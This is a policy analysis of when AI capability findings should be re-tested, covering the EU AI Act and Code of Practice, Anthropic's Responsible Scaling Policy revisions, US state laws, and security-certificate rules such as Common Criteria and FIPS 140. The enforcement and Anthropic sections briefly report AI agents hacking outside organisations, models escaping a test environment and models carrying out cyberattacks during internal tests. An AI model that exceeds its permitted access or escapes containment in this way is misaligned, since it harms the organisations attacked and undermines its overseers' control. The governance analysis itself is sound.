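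A new test method can undermine these comparisons. Suppose the model that scored 31 is a reference model, and its developer skipped parts of the assessment for three smaller models by comparing them with it. If the re-test gives 46 and the developer can no longer treat the risks as acceptable, all three lose their exemption. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the skipped parts. The reference model is probably more dangerous, but it has no fixed deadline, only "a reasonable amount of time".

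The models' ranking may also change. For example, when METR changed its software, its estimate fell for o3 and rose for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks. Those models come from different companies, and two related models might respond more alike. Still, a model that scores just below its reference model on a quick benchmark could score above it with better elicitation. Developers must allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but they again decide how wide it should be.

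The rules are particularly weak when the reference model predates the chapter's publication. Such a model needs no assessment under the Code, so a newer model can avoid testing because it resembles one that nobody has tested to the Code's standard.

### Who decides what "materially" means

The developer is the first to decide whether the duty applies, because the duty depends on what it has reasonable grounds to believe. A merely convenient belief does not meet the "reasonable" standard, but the chapter's glossary does not define "materially".

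The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the chapter, on who within a company is responsible for risk, by considering the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding provisions and the purpose. Lawyers might approach the word "material" in the same way. In its ordinary meaning, a "material" improvement is any that is more than trivial. The surrounding provisions suggest measuring materiality by risk rather than points, since the rules on reference models let developers disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. As for purpose, a recital calls for an interpretation "focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation", which favours an update in doubtful cases. Together, these suggest that a new method is material if it could plausibly move a model into a higher risk tier,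 even if it adds only a few points.

The AI Office can disagree with a developer's judgement only if it knows about it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. The criticism is slightly too strong for signatories, who must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. But a decision not to update a report produces no new report, so the AI Office would have to notice independently that test methods had improved before it could ask about that decision.

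The AI Office has experts who could notice when a test method has materially improved. A panel of 60 independent experts supports its work, and according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, will help with model testing and evaluation. The AI Office also meets the Code's signatories in a taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the July 2026 meeting covered how to implement specific measures in the safety chapter. Any of these groups or the adviser could help the AI Office announce that a particular method had materially improved. Every developer would then learn of the improvement on the same day, which would settle when the reasonable time begins. The Code does not require such an announcement,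 and without one, each company can date the improvement differently.

### Article 111 concerns duties, not findings

Under Article 111, the rules that apply to a product depend on when it reached the market and, for many products, whether its design has changed since. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the article in July 2026. It also set new dates for the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards developers need to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities responsible for enforcement.

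The amended Article 111 covers older products, and the dates for high-risk systems depend on which part of the Act classifies them as high-risk.

| Product | On the market before | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as certain biometric systems | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
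| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Parts of certain large EU IT systems | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must comply with the rules on marking their output by 2 December 2026 |

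For high-risk systems, the exemption covers a type and model rather than individual units. According to a recital in the amending regulation, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling identical units without additional certification. A company that sells the first unit of a biometric system on 1 December 2027 could therefore still sell the same design years later. If it significantly changes the design after the cut-off, it must comply in full, including by having a conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The Act's prohibitions apply regardless of the exemption.

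The regulation's term for this is "grace period", but it has no end date for systems not intended for public authorities. It also differs from a grace period for an old finding, where the developer has passed an earlier version of the required test. The developer of an exempt high-risk system may never have taken a test under the AI Act, so there may be no finding to preserve. Article 111 postpones or waives the duty to show compliance, but does not address whether any earlier test of the system was accurate.

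Suppose researchers develop a better test for bias in 2029 and find that an exempt system makes far more errors for some groups than its maker had reported. The design is unchanged, so Article 111 still exempts the maker from the high-risk requirements, although other laws may apply. Under the Code, a comparable discovery about a general-purpose model would oblige its developer to reassess it. Article 111 also does not address systems that pass a conformity assessment based on a standard that is later revised, since the article concerns systems from before the duties began.

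For general-purpose models, the article only delays compliance. A developer that released a model on 1 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while one that released a model two days later had to comply immediately. Some of the older models can serve as reference models under the Code. If their developers use the Code to meet the 2027 deadline, they will have to assess these models with the methods of 2027, and the results may differ considerably from those they published at release. A model that then turned out to be unsafe would lose its reference status, and the developer would have six months to deal with any newer models that relied on it.

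### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of global annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission nevertheless describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first step, with the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

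The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, how developers handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The public accounts do not mention updates to Model Reports or re-tests of older models. But outside evaluation and monitoring are two of the main ways a developer would learn that its old tests had missed something, so the questions at least cover practices on which Measure 7.6 depends.

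In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases" in response to a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Under the Code, serious incidents are a separate reason to update a Model Report, so even a firm decision in these cases might not clarify when a better test method requires an update.

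The AI Office may already have discussed such updates with developers privately. Developers send Model Reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. No authority has yet had to decide under Article 111 whether a change to an older design is significant, because the first cut-off for high-risk systems is a year away.

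## AI developers' own reassessment rules

Before the EU's Code existed, some AI developers had already promised to re-test their models. The most useful example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023. For more than two years, the policy treated improvements in elicitation as a reason for a new assessment, until Anthropic removed that rule in February 2026.

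Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use biological weapons. Until February 2026, Anthropic could keep its standard safeguards only while it could show that its models were far enough below each threshold. Otherwise, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic therefore had to show again from time to time that its models were still far enough below, and the policy specified when.

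### Four times the compute or six months

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first made a quick preliminary assessment of "both new and existing models, as needed". They were checking whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which meant a rise of at least four times in effective compute.
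- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. A fourfold rise means the new model does as well as the old one would have with four times the training computation.

The second condition could apply to a model whose weights had not changed. If the model that scored 31 had been Anthropic's, it could have counted as "notably more capable" six months later. The wording is odd, but it makes sense if capability means what a skilled user could get out of the model.

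A comprehensive assessment had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get dangerous results from the model. The researchers had to test versions of the model without the safety training that might hide an ability, and do at least some basic fine-tuning. Anthropic also had to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round. For the model that scored 31 against a limit of 40, Anthropic would have had to consider whether better methods could add 9 points within six months.

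The rule had a gap because it compared each model with the last model assessed, not with its own last test. A company that fully assesses a new flagship every four months could argue that six months of improvements never accumulate. This does little harm while the flagship stays below the threshold, since an older, weaker model is probably below it too. But if the flagship crosses the threshold and gets stronger safeguards, its result cannot show that the older model is still below the threshold, and the evidence for that may be a finding from a year earlier.

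### Why Anthropic used the calendar

Anthropic measured progress in elicitation by calendar time because, according to version 2.2, "we do not yet have a metric" for its effect. A developer can measure progress in training by running the same automated tests on each new model, but to measure progress in elicitation, it has to apply the new methods to an old model. A trigger based on that measurement would therefore require most of the work of a re-test just to decide whether to re-test.

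A date-based rule avoids this problem and is very easy to check, but it treats all six-month periods and all subjects alike. Better elicitation raises scores much more in some subjects than in others, so after six months one result could be badly out of date and another barely affected.

The original interval was three months. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. Some evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation", and said that the shorter one had made teams put frequent testing ahead of better methods. A regulator could face the same problem, because the people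 who re-test old models would often otherwise be improving the test.

### The dispute over "routinely"

Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether either condition had been met. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an October 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, called this word "problematic" and asked for a commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team who had worked on the policy replied that the objection was contradictory, because the policy already contained that commitment.

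The critic replied that if "routinely" means every two months, staff might check after five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven and a half. Another commenter thought the revision was meant to set when testing starts, since a deadline for finishing is awkward when nobody knows how long the work will take. The critic accepted that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, but mainly wanted a commitment that outsiders could cite when comparing companies.

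The critic was right about the text. Seven months later, version 2.2 still used the word "routinely", although it also said that testing should "ideally" finish within about a month of the trigger. A treaty's inspectors, unlike Anthropic's staff, could not rely on knowing what the company intended, so a treaty would need one date for starting a re-test and another for finishing it.

The two sides were closer on whether weak elicitation had made the earlier findings wrong. Anthropic had called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, which the critic did not believe. The staff member conceded that there had been "significant under-elicitation" but said the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have pushed them over. The critic had already said much the same. This argument would not apply to a model close to a threshold.

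### Risk Reports in place of the trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped both conditions. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

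| Versions | When Anthropic reassesses | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (from September 2023) | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Evaluate its models for the next level of dangerous capability |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of elicitation improvements | Carry out a comprehensive assessment, including new tests |
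| 3.0 to 3.4 (from February 2026) | Every three to six months | Publish a Risk Report on all publicly deployed models |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not require models to be re-tested when methods improve. For each model covered, the report must give the results of capability evaluations and any other evidence Anthropic considered, but the policy sets no limit on how old the evaluations may be, so a report could repeat a result from a year earlier. Anthropic may also analyse similar models together. Elicitation now appears only in the policy's changelog.

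Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Discovering a better way to test an old model does not trigger an analysis. Each report must also review changes in safeguards, missed safety goals and decisions to use new models internally since the last report. For those internal decisions alone, the policy calls for Anthropic to consider whether new information has changed the assessment.

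The new rule therefore requires regular reassessment but not re-testing. It is wider than the old one, which Anthropic could arguably satisfy by testing only its newest model. It also commits the company to candor and to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. If Anthropic's staff knew that a model recorded at 31 would now score 46, they would have to disclose this for their report to be honest. But the policy does not require anyone to run the test that would reveal it. Under the EU Code, which Anthropic has signed, better methods are still grounds for an update.

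An Anthropic risk report may add little about older models. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor, Model 2. According to its table of contents, the part on misaligned models in high-stakes settings starts on page 17 and covers all other models in about one page, starting on page 75. That may be enough if the older models are clearly weaker and therefore less dangerous, but it leaves little room for new results on each of them.

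### Anthropic's reasons for the change

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and that the science of evaluation could not settle whether a model had crossed one. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.

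Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described a second reason for it in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause development while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. He expects Risk Reports to make honesty easier because they only have to describe the current level of risk, whatever it is.

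Neither account gives a separate reason for removing the six-month trigger. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund do not include the removal in their list of changes. They focus on the end of Anthropic's implied promise to pause and note that Anthropic still largely reports on itself.

The argument from ambiguity explains why re-testing the strongest models might achieve little. If a model already passes the quick tests and has the stronger safeguards, passing by a wider margin changes nothing. The argument is much weaker for an older model that still has lighter safeguards because it once failed those tests, since a re-test with better elicitation could change that finding.

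Karnofsky's point also applies to regulators. If a bad result automatically takes a product off the market, the developer will resist running the test, and a company that tests its own models can choose not to run it. Using an outside evaluator would remove much of the pressure to skip the test without making the consequences milder.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' policies as they stood in December 2025, including version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Both are among the nine policies that cover when or how often to evaluate models and the seven that address full elicitation. According to METR, evaluations usually take place before deployment, during training and after deployment.

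Testing after deployment could catch an outdated finding, depending on what prompts the test. A commitment to test "after deployment" is much looser than Anthropic's old six-month commitment, and it does not by itself require retesting when methods improve.

The thresholds in both frameworks would still matter if someone re-tested a released model. OpenAI requires safeguards for a model with "High" capability before deployment, so if a re-test shows that a released model was "High" all along, the deadline for those safeguards has already passed. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels by the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, so a better test could show that a released model had been at a critical level from the start.

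### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it assesses whether its models have dangerous capabilities. This part of the law leaves the method and timing to the developer. A duty to re-test when methods improve would therefore have to come from the developer's own framework. The law would then make that commitment binding, which gives cautious developers a reason to leave it out.

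Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says includes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. Removing the six-month rule from the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore did not in itself change what the company had promised under the law. Williams and Freund also mention the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires. These give a developer a regular occasion to reconsider a finding, though not necessarily to re-test the model.

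New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise requires developers to publish a framework. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could ask why a company still relies on an old result. According to these sources, though, none of the three laws expressly requires a developer to re-test a released model when test methods improve.

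### Revised findings so far

No developer appears to have published a revised finding on a released model because a better test gave a different result. Anthropic came close in August 2026, when its Risk Report raised its rating of the risk that models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests. Testing produced that evidence by accident, not through an improved method.

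In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) writes that the same report also downgraded a verdict from February. The apparent cause was the gap in safeguards described in the headline, which is unrelated to how well the models had been tested.

The lack of published examples of re-tests changing a developer's original findings is hard to interpret. Developers may have re-tested older models and confirmed the original findings, or found something different and not published it. They may also have run few re-tests, since evaluators at a company that releases a stronger model every few months have more urgent work.

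## Security certificates for unchanged products

Makers of chips, smart cards and payment terminals sell their products with security certificates, which a product earns by surviving attacks in a laboratory. The product then stays in use for years while attackers learn new methods, so certification bodies have had to write rules for products that have not changed but may have become easier to break. The European Union revised its rules in December 2025.

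### What a certificate records

This section covers certificates based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The manufacturer writes a security target, which describes what the product should protect and against which threats. A laboratory examines the design and attacks the product, and a separate certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

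The laboratory tries harder to break the product's security at higher levels of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), which run from 1 to 5. At level 5, a product must resist attackers with "high" attack potential. Evaluators rate each attack by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product it requires. A product can pass even if an attack works, as long as the attack is too demanding for attackers at the chosen level.

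Suppose in 2022 specialists needed four months and an expensive laser to extract the key from a smart card. By 2026, someone has published instructions, and a competent engineer can do it in a week. The card hasn't changed, but it no longer resists the type of attacker specified in its certificate.

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) is an agreement among national authorities to recognise each other's security certificates. According to its *Certificate validity* (2021), a certificate is technically valid only at the moment of issue, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. Certificates had no end date until the CCRA limited their validity from June 2019, with a default of five years. The CCRA calls this "administrative validity", which governs matters such as how long a product stays on the public list, so the five years are not an estimate of how long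 the product will remain secure.

A finding about an AI model becomes outdated for much the same reason. A Common Criteria certificate at least states the level of effort, so readers know which attackers it covers. Evaluators could provide similar information with an AI finding by recording the token budget and the tools used.

### Where the likeness to AI testing stops

A chip's result is easier to update than an AI score because a single feasible attack is enough to defeat a certificate, whereas an AI score usually summarises results on many tasks. Under CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the laboratory can start from its old list of potential weaknesses, change their ratings, and run new attacks where needed. Evaluators can do some of that work on paper, but they have to run an AI model's tasks again to learn what a better scaffold would achieve.

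Re-tested chips also mostly look less secure than before, because known attack methods usually remain available. But an AI model's measured capability can fall when a test improves, as it did for both GPT-4 versions in METR's revision. Security rules are therefore a poor guide for a developer whose model was wrongly placed above the limit.

Manufacturers of secure chips also have a stronger commercial incentive to re-test than AI developers do. Their buyers want a chip that resists attack, so a fresh certificate is a selling point. Buyers of an AI model generally want it to be capable, so its developer gains little from re-testing it against a capability limit unless the old finding is about to expire.

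### Five years, with changes in between

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules for EUCC, the EU's certification scheme, which has applied since 27 February 2025. Manufacturers may not assess their own products. The certification body chooses how long each certificate lasts, up to five years, or longer if the national cybersecurity authority agrees. The manufacturer may advertise a product as certified only if it is "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated.

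If the manufacturer changes the product, it must send the certification body an analysis of the effects. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme, distinguishes minor changes from major ones. A minor change does not adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate, and the certification body records it in a maintenance report without issuing a new certificate. A major change may adversely affect that assurance, so the laboratory must re-evaluate the product, reusing earlier results that still apply. Fixing an exploitable vulnerability counts as major, and several minor changes can add up to a major one.

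The CCRA's continuity rules state that maintenance does not take new attack methods into account. A product could therefore have a maintenance report from last month and an attack analysis from four years ago. A regulator of AI models could also make an old finding look current by redating it when approving a small update to the model.

The manufacturer must also keep a specimen of the certified product for at least five years after the certificate is withdrawn. An AI treaty could set the same period for keeping a model's weights.

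### Re-assessment when only the threat has changed

For an unchanged product, Annex IV of the EU regulation provides a procedure called re-assessment. It applies where there is a need to assess "changes in the threat environment", and has four steps:

1. Someone submits a request to the certification body.
2. The laboratory that did the earlier evaluation repeats the parts that the new threats might affect, mainly the vulnerability analysis. It also collects fresh evidence that the manufacturer's development environment is still secure.
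3. The laboratory updates its technical report.
4. The certification body reviews the report, decides what happens to the certificate, and sends its own report to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, for publication.

Using the same laboratory saves time, since its staff already know the product. The drawback is that they may repeat an earlier oversight.

Under the international rules, re-assessment uses the original security target and the original AVA_VAN level. Evaluators may consider new attacks, but they cannot add new things for the product to protect. This mostly keeps a change of method separate from a change of limit, but the rules for rating attacks can change too. For example, if a new rating document gives less weight to expensive equipment, a product may fail at its old level even though no one has found a new attack.

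The original EU text listed four actions a certification body could take after a review, but only the December 2025 amendment tied them to the review's result. Under the international rules, the consequences differ and also depend on whether the re-assessment report is published.

| Result of the re-assessment | EU scheme since December 2025 | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| The product still resists attackers at its certified level | The certificate is confirmed, or replaced by one with the same scope and a later expiry date | With publication, the certificate's validity is extended, by default for five years. Without publication, nothing changes. |
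| The product no longer resists them | The certificate is withdrawn, and the certification body may issue a new one with a different scope | With publication, the certificate stays valid, and the level the product now reaches is made public. Without publication, the certificate moves to the archive and is no longer valid. |

A "different scope" will usually mean a narrower one. The new certificate might leave out a function that attackers can now break, or state a lower AVA_VAN level. Even when the certification body only narrows the scope, it has to withdraw the old certificate so that users can see what the current certificate covers.

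A product can fail an international re-assessment and keep its certificate. If a certificate describes the product only as it was on the day of issue, a later failure does not make it false, and buyers can read the new result and choose another product. The revised rules, published in Japanese as CCRA's *保証継続* (2024), keep the same four outcomes.

The EU approach suits a capability limit better, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm never chose to use it. Under a similar rule, the treaty's regulator would withdraw the "below the limit" finding from the model that scored 31 and then 46. It could replace it with a narrower finding, perhaps one that covers the model only when its developer hosts it and blocks hacking requests.

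The old certificate normally stands until the re-assessment is finished. The certification body can suspend it for up to 42 days at first while the manufacturer works on a remedy, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total. A suspended certificate remains formally valid, but the manufacturer must stop advertising the product as certified and tell purchasers why. An AI regulator could use the same intermediate status when an early run suggests that a model is over the limit but the full re-test is weeks away.

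### Evaluations already under way

Laboratories use supporting papers that the EU calls "state-of-the-art documents", some of which explain how to rate attacks. The December 2025 amendment updated the rating documents for smart cards and for devices such as payment terminals from version 1.2 to version 2, and changed how such updates take effect.

Under a rule added to the European Commission's regulation in January 2025, new documents applied from a single date, with no general exception for evaluations in progress. A laboratory's method could therefore become outdated halfway through its work. Under the new Article 48(4), documents apply only to certification processes that start on or after the date the amendment takes effect, unless the Commission specifies otherwise. This amendment took effect on 29 December 2025, so a manufacturer whose evaluation started on 28 December can finish under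 version 1.2, while one that started a day later must use version 2. The Commission made the change because switching documents partway could disrupt the evaluation and delay the certificate.

Re-assessments count as new processes, so a laboratory re-assessing an old product uses the current documents. But a new document does not by itself reopen any certificate. If a certification body issued a five-year certificate under version 1.2 in November 2025, the manufacturer could keep it until November 2030 without meeting version 2. Article 48(4) determines which method applies to a re-assessment but does not specify whether one is required.

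Under the article, manufacturers also benefit from applying just before a revision, and they have no deadline for finishing. The Commission was stricter when it closed the national schemes that EUCC replaced. Manufacturers had 12 months from the regulation's entry into force to start an evaluation under a national scheme, and 24 months from the same date to finish it. An AI protocol could also set deadlines for starting and finishing, but with much shorter periods, since METR's evaluations typically take weeks rather than many months.

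### From version 3.1 to CC:2022

In November 2022, the CCRA published CC:2022 to replace Common Criteria version 3.1, last revised in April 2017. Five months later, its *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) set different time limits for different uses of the old version. Some of these limits concern protection profiles, which are standard sets of requirements for a type of product, such as passport chips.

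| Use of version 3.1 | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Start a first evaluation | 30 June 2024 |
| Start a first evaluation against a profile that demands exact conformance | 31 December 2025 |
| Base a CC:2022 security target on a version 3.1 profile | 31 December 2027 |
| After 30 June 2024, start a re-assessment or re-evaluation | Two years after the product's first certification |

The two-year window depends on the age of the certificate, not the date of the revision. The manufacturer of a card first certified on 1 September 2023 could start a re-assessment under version 3.1 until 1 September 2025. For a card first certified in 2021, the two years had passed by the June 2024 cut-off, so version 3.1 was no longer an option from July 2024. *Transposition des normes CC:2022 et CEM:2022 dans le schéma français de certification* (2024), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, specifies that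 the request must arrive within two years of the first certificate's date.

This kind of window would suit AI findings because the old protocol would become unavailable first for the oldest findings, which usually predate the most improvements in elicitation. It would also spread out the work, whereas a single end date would send every developer to the evaluators in the same month.

The EU could not adopt the June 2024 date because EUCC was not yet in operation. Europalov's *Cybersikkerhetsforordningen*, a Norwegian page on the amendment that set the EU's dates, reproduces the Commission's explanation. The EU instead allows certification bodies to issue certificates under version 3.1 until 31 December 2027. A slow laboratory does not harm a manufacturer that has met a deadline for starting, but under a deadline for issuing, the manufacturer may have to begin again under the new version.

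If valid for five years, the last version 3.1 certificates in the EU could run until the end of 2032, ten years after CC:2022 appeared. Where EU law requires a particular protection profile, as it does for the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours, manufacturers may use one based on even earlier revisions, with no end date.

Such a long overlap is tolerable partly because the authorities treat the two versions as equally demanding. The CCRA members declare on their *Publications* page that the standard's assurance levels are equivalent across versions, so a manufacturer can build a CC:2022 product on a chip certified under version 3.1. Accepting old results without adjustment is reasonable when a revision mainly reorganises the requirements, and other documents and the laboratories' own skill keep evaluations up to date with current attack methods. It would have been wrong for METR's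 revision, which lowered some models' scores and raised others.

AI test protocols can also change much faster than the Common Criteria. A later edition of one part of the standard, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-3:2026* (2026), came out in May 2026, before the move to the 2022 edition was complete. Common Criteria users can cope with two or three editions at once, but at METR's recent pace of about ten months between updates, a five-year overlap would leave a regulator comparing findings from about six versions of a protocol.

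### Who can start a re-assessment, and how often it happens

In the EU, three parties can start a re-assessment. The manufacturer can request a review when its certificate has less than nine months left, when something has changed that could affect the product's security, or when it wants to confirm that the product resists current attacks. The certification body can decide on a review "for other justified reasons". The national authority must check at least 4% of certificates every year, chosen by risk, and can ask the certification body to put those products through the re-assessment procedure.

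An authority that checked only the minimum and never picked the same certificate twice would check about one in five certificates over five years. It need not order a re-assessment each time, so the share re-assessed could be much lower. But it selects certificates based on risk, which should make each check more useful than a random one.

Customers and independent researchers cannot order a re-assessment, though they can send in evidence. The international rules describe re-assessment as requested by the certificate holder, "ad hoc or on a periodical basis". But a manufacturer that receives information about a potential vulnerability in a certified product must analyse it, and must report to the certification body or the national authority if the certificate is likely to be affected. Outsiders can therefore challenge an old result between scheduled reviews.

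Nobody appears to publish a count of re-assessments. The international rules let a manufacturer keep the report private, so a count of public reports would miss some. EUCC reports go to ENISA for publication, but the scheme is less than two years old, and its first five-year certificates will not expire until 2030. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from Sweden's certification body CSEC, names only re-evaluation and maintenance as routes, although the international rules it is based on also include re-assessment. This is weak evidence that re-assessment is uncommon in Sweden.

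Expiring certificates probably prompt more re-assessments than news of better attacks does. A manufacturer with four years left on its EU certificate gains little from a new test and risks losing the certificate, but one with six months left needs a re-assessment if it wants to keep advertising the product as certified.

### Cryptographic weaknesses that "have always existed"

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The discovery did not change the chips that use an affected algorithm, and their certificates may have been the correct result of the test at the time.

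The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Secrecy gives defenders time but makes re-assessment almost impossible, because laboratories look for new attacks largely in public sources and cannot rate the time and equipment needed for an attack they know nothing about. The duty to analyse a potential vulnerability is also hard to apply, because the companies did not identify any particular manufacturer's product as vulnerable. Existing certificates presumably remain valid for now.

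If the details become public, many certificates could come into question on the same day, including those issued under the separate US programme for cryptographic modules. In the EU, the effect on each certificate would depend first on what it covers. The Common Criteria leave the assessment of algorithms' mathematical strength to national schemes, so a laboratory may have tested whether a chip leaks its key but relied on others' judgement that the algorithm was sound.

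If the weakness does fall within the certificate, the outcome depends on whether the manufacturer can fix it. A software update that replaces the algorithm would be a major change and require a re-evaluation. If the original certificate covered a procedure for urgent patches, the manufacturer could install the update while the laboratory checked it. If the algorithm is built into the hardware and attackers the product was certified to resist could exploit the weakness, the certification body would have to withdraw the certificate.

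Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the deadline for switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. When a known weakness affects every product that uses an algorithm, testing each one adds little, and setting one retirement date for all of them is quicker. An AI regulator could rarely do this, because better elicitation raises some models' scores more than others.

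The secrecy would cause the same difficulty for a treaty's inspectors as it does for the laboratories. A developer that discovers how to get much better performance from existing models may have good reason not to publish the method, but inspectors who do not know it will keep recording 31 for a model that could score 46. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public. A treaty would need a similar confidential channel, and its evaluators would need permission to use what they learn through it.

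## The replacement of the US cryptographic module standard

US government agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use a cryptographic module that has passed an official test. The module is the part of a product that does the encrypting, such as a chip or a software library. In 2019 the government replaced the standard for this test, FIPS 140-2, with FIPS 140-3. Certificates under the old standard could remain active until 21 September 2026, seven years after the new one took effect. That date has passed, so the whole transition can be judged.

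The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the certification programme with Canada's cybersecurity agency. An accredited laboratory tests the module, then NIST reviews its report and issues a certificate. Under the policy in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted by a module without a certificate counts as "unprotected plaintext", so vendors cannot sell an uncertified module to agencies, however well it is engineered.

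### The schedule

FIPS 140-3 changed procedures more than requirements. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* reports "few major technical requirement changes". But the new standard refers to international documents instead of listing the requirements itself, so NIST and the laboratories had to change how they ran the programme.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2019 | The Secretary of Commerce approves FIPS 140-3 |
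| 22 September 2019 | FIPS 140-3 takes effect |
| 22 September 2020 | NIST starts accepting test reports under FIPS 140-3 |
| 22 September 2021 | NIST stops accepting FIPS 140-2 reports for new certificates, unless the vendor had a laboratory contract before 15 June 2021 and NIST has accepted an extension request |
| 1 April 2022 | NIST stops accepting FIPS 140-2 reports for any new certificate |
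| 21 September 2026 | Last day on which a FIPS 140-2 certificate can be active |

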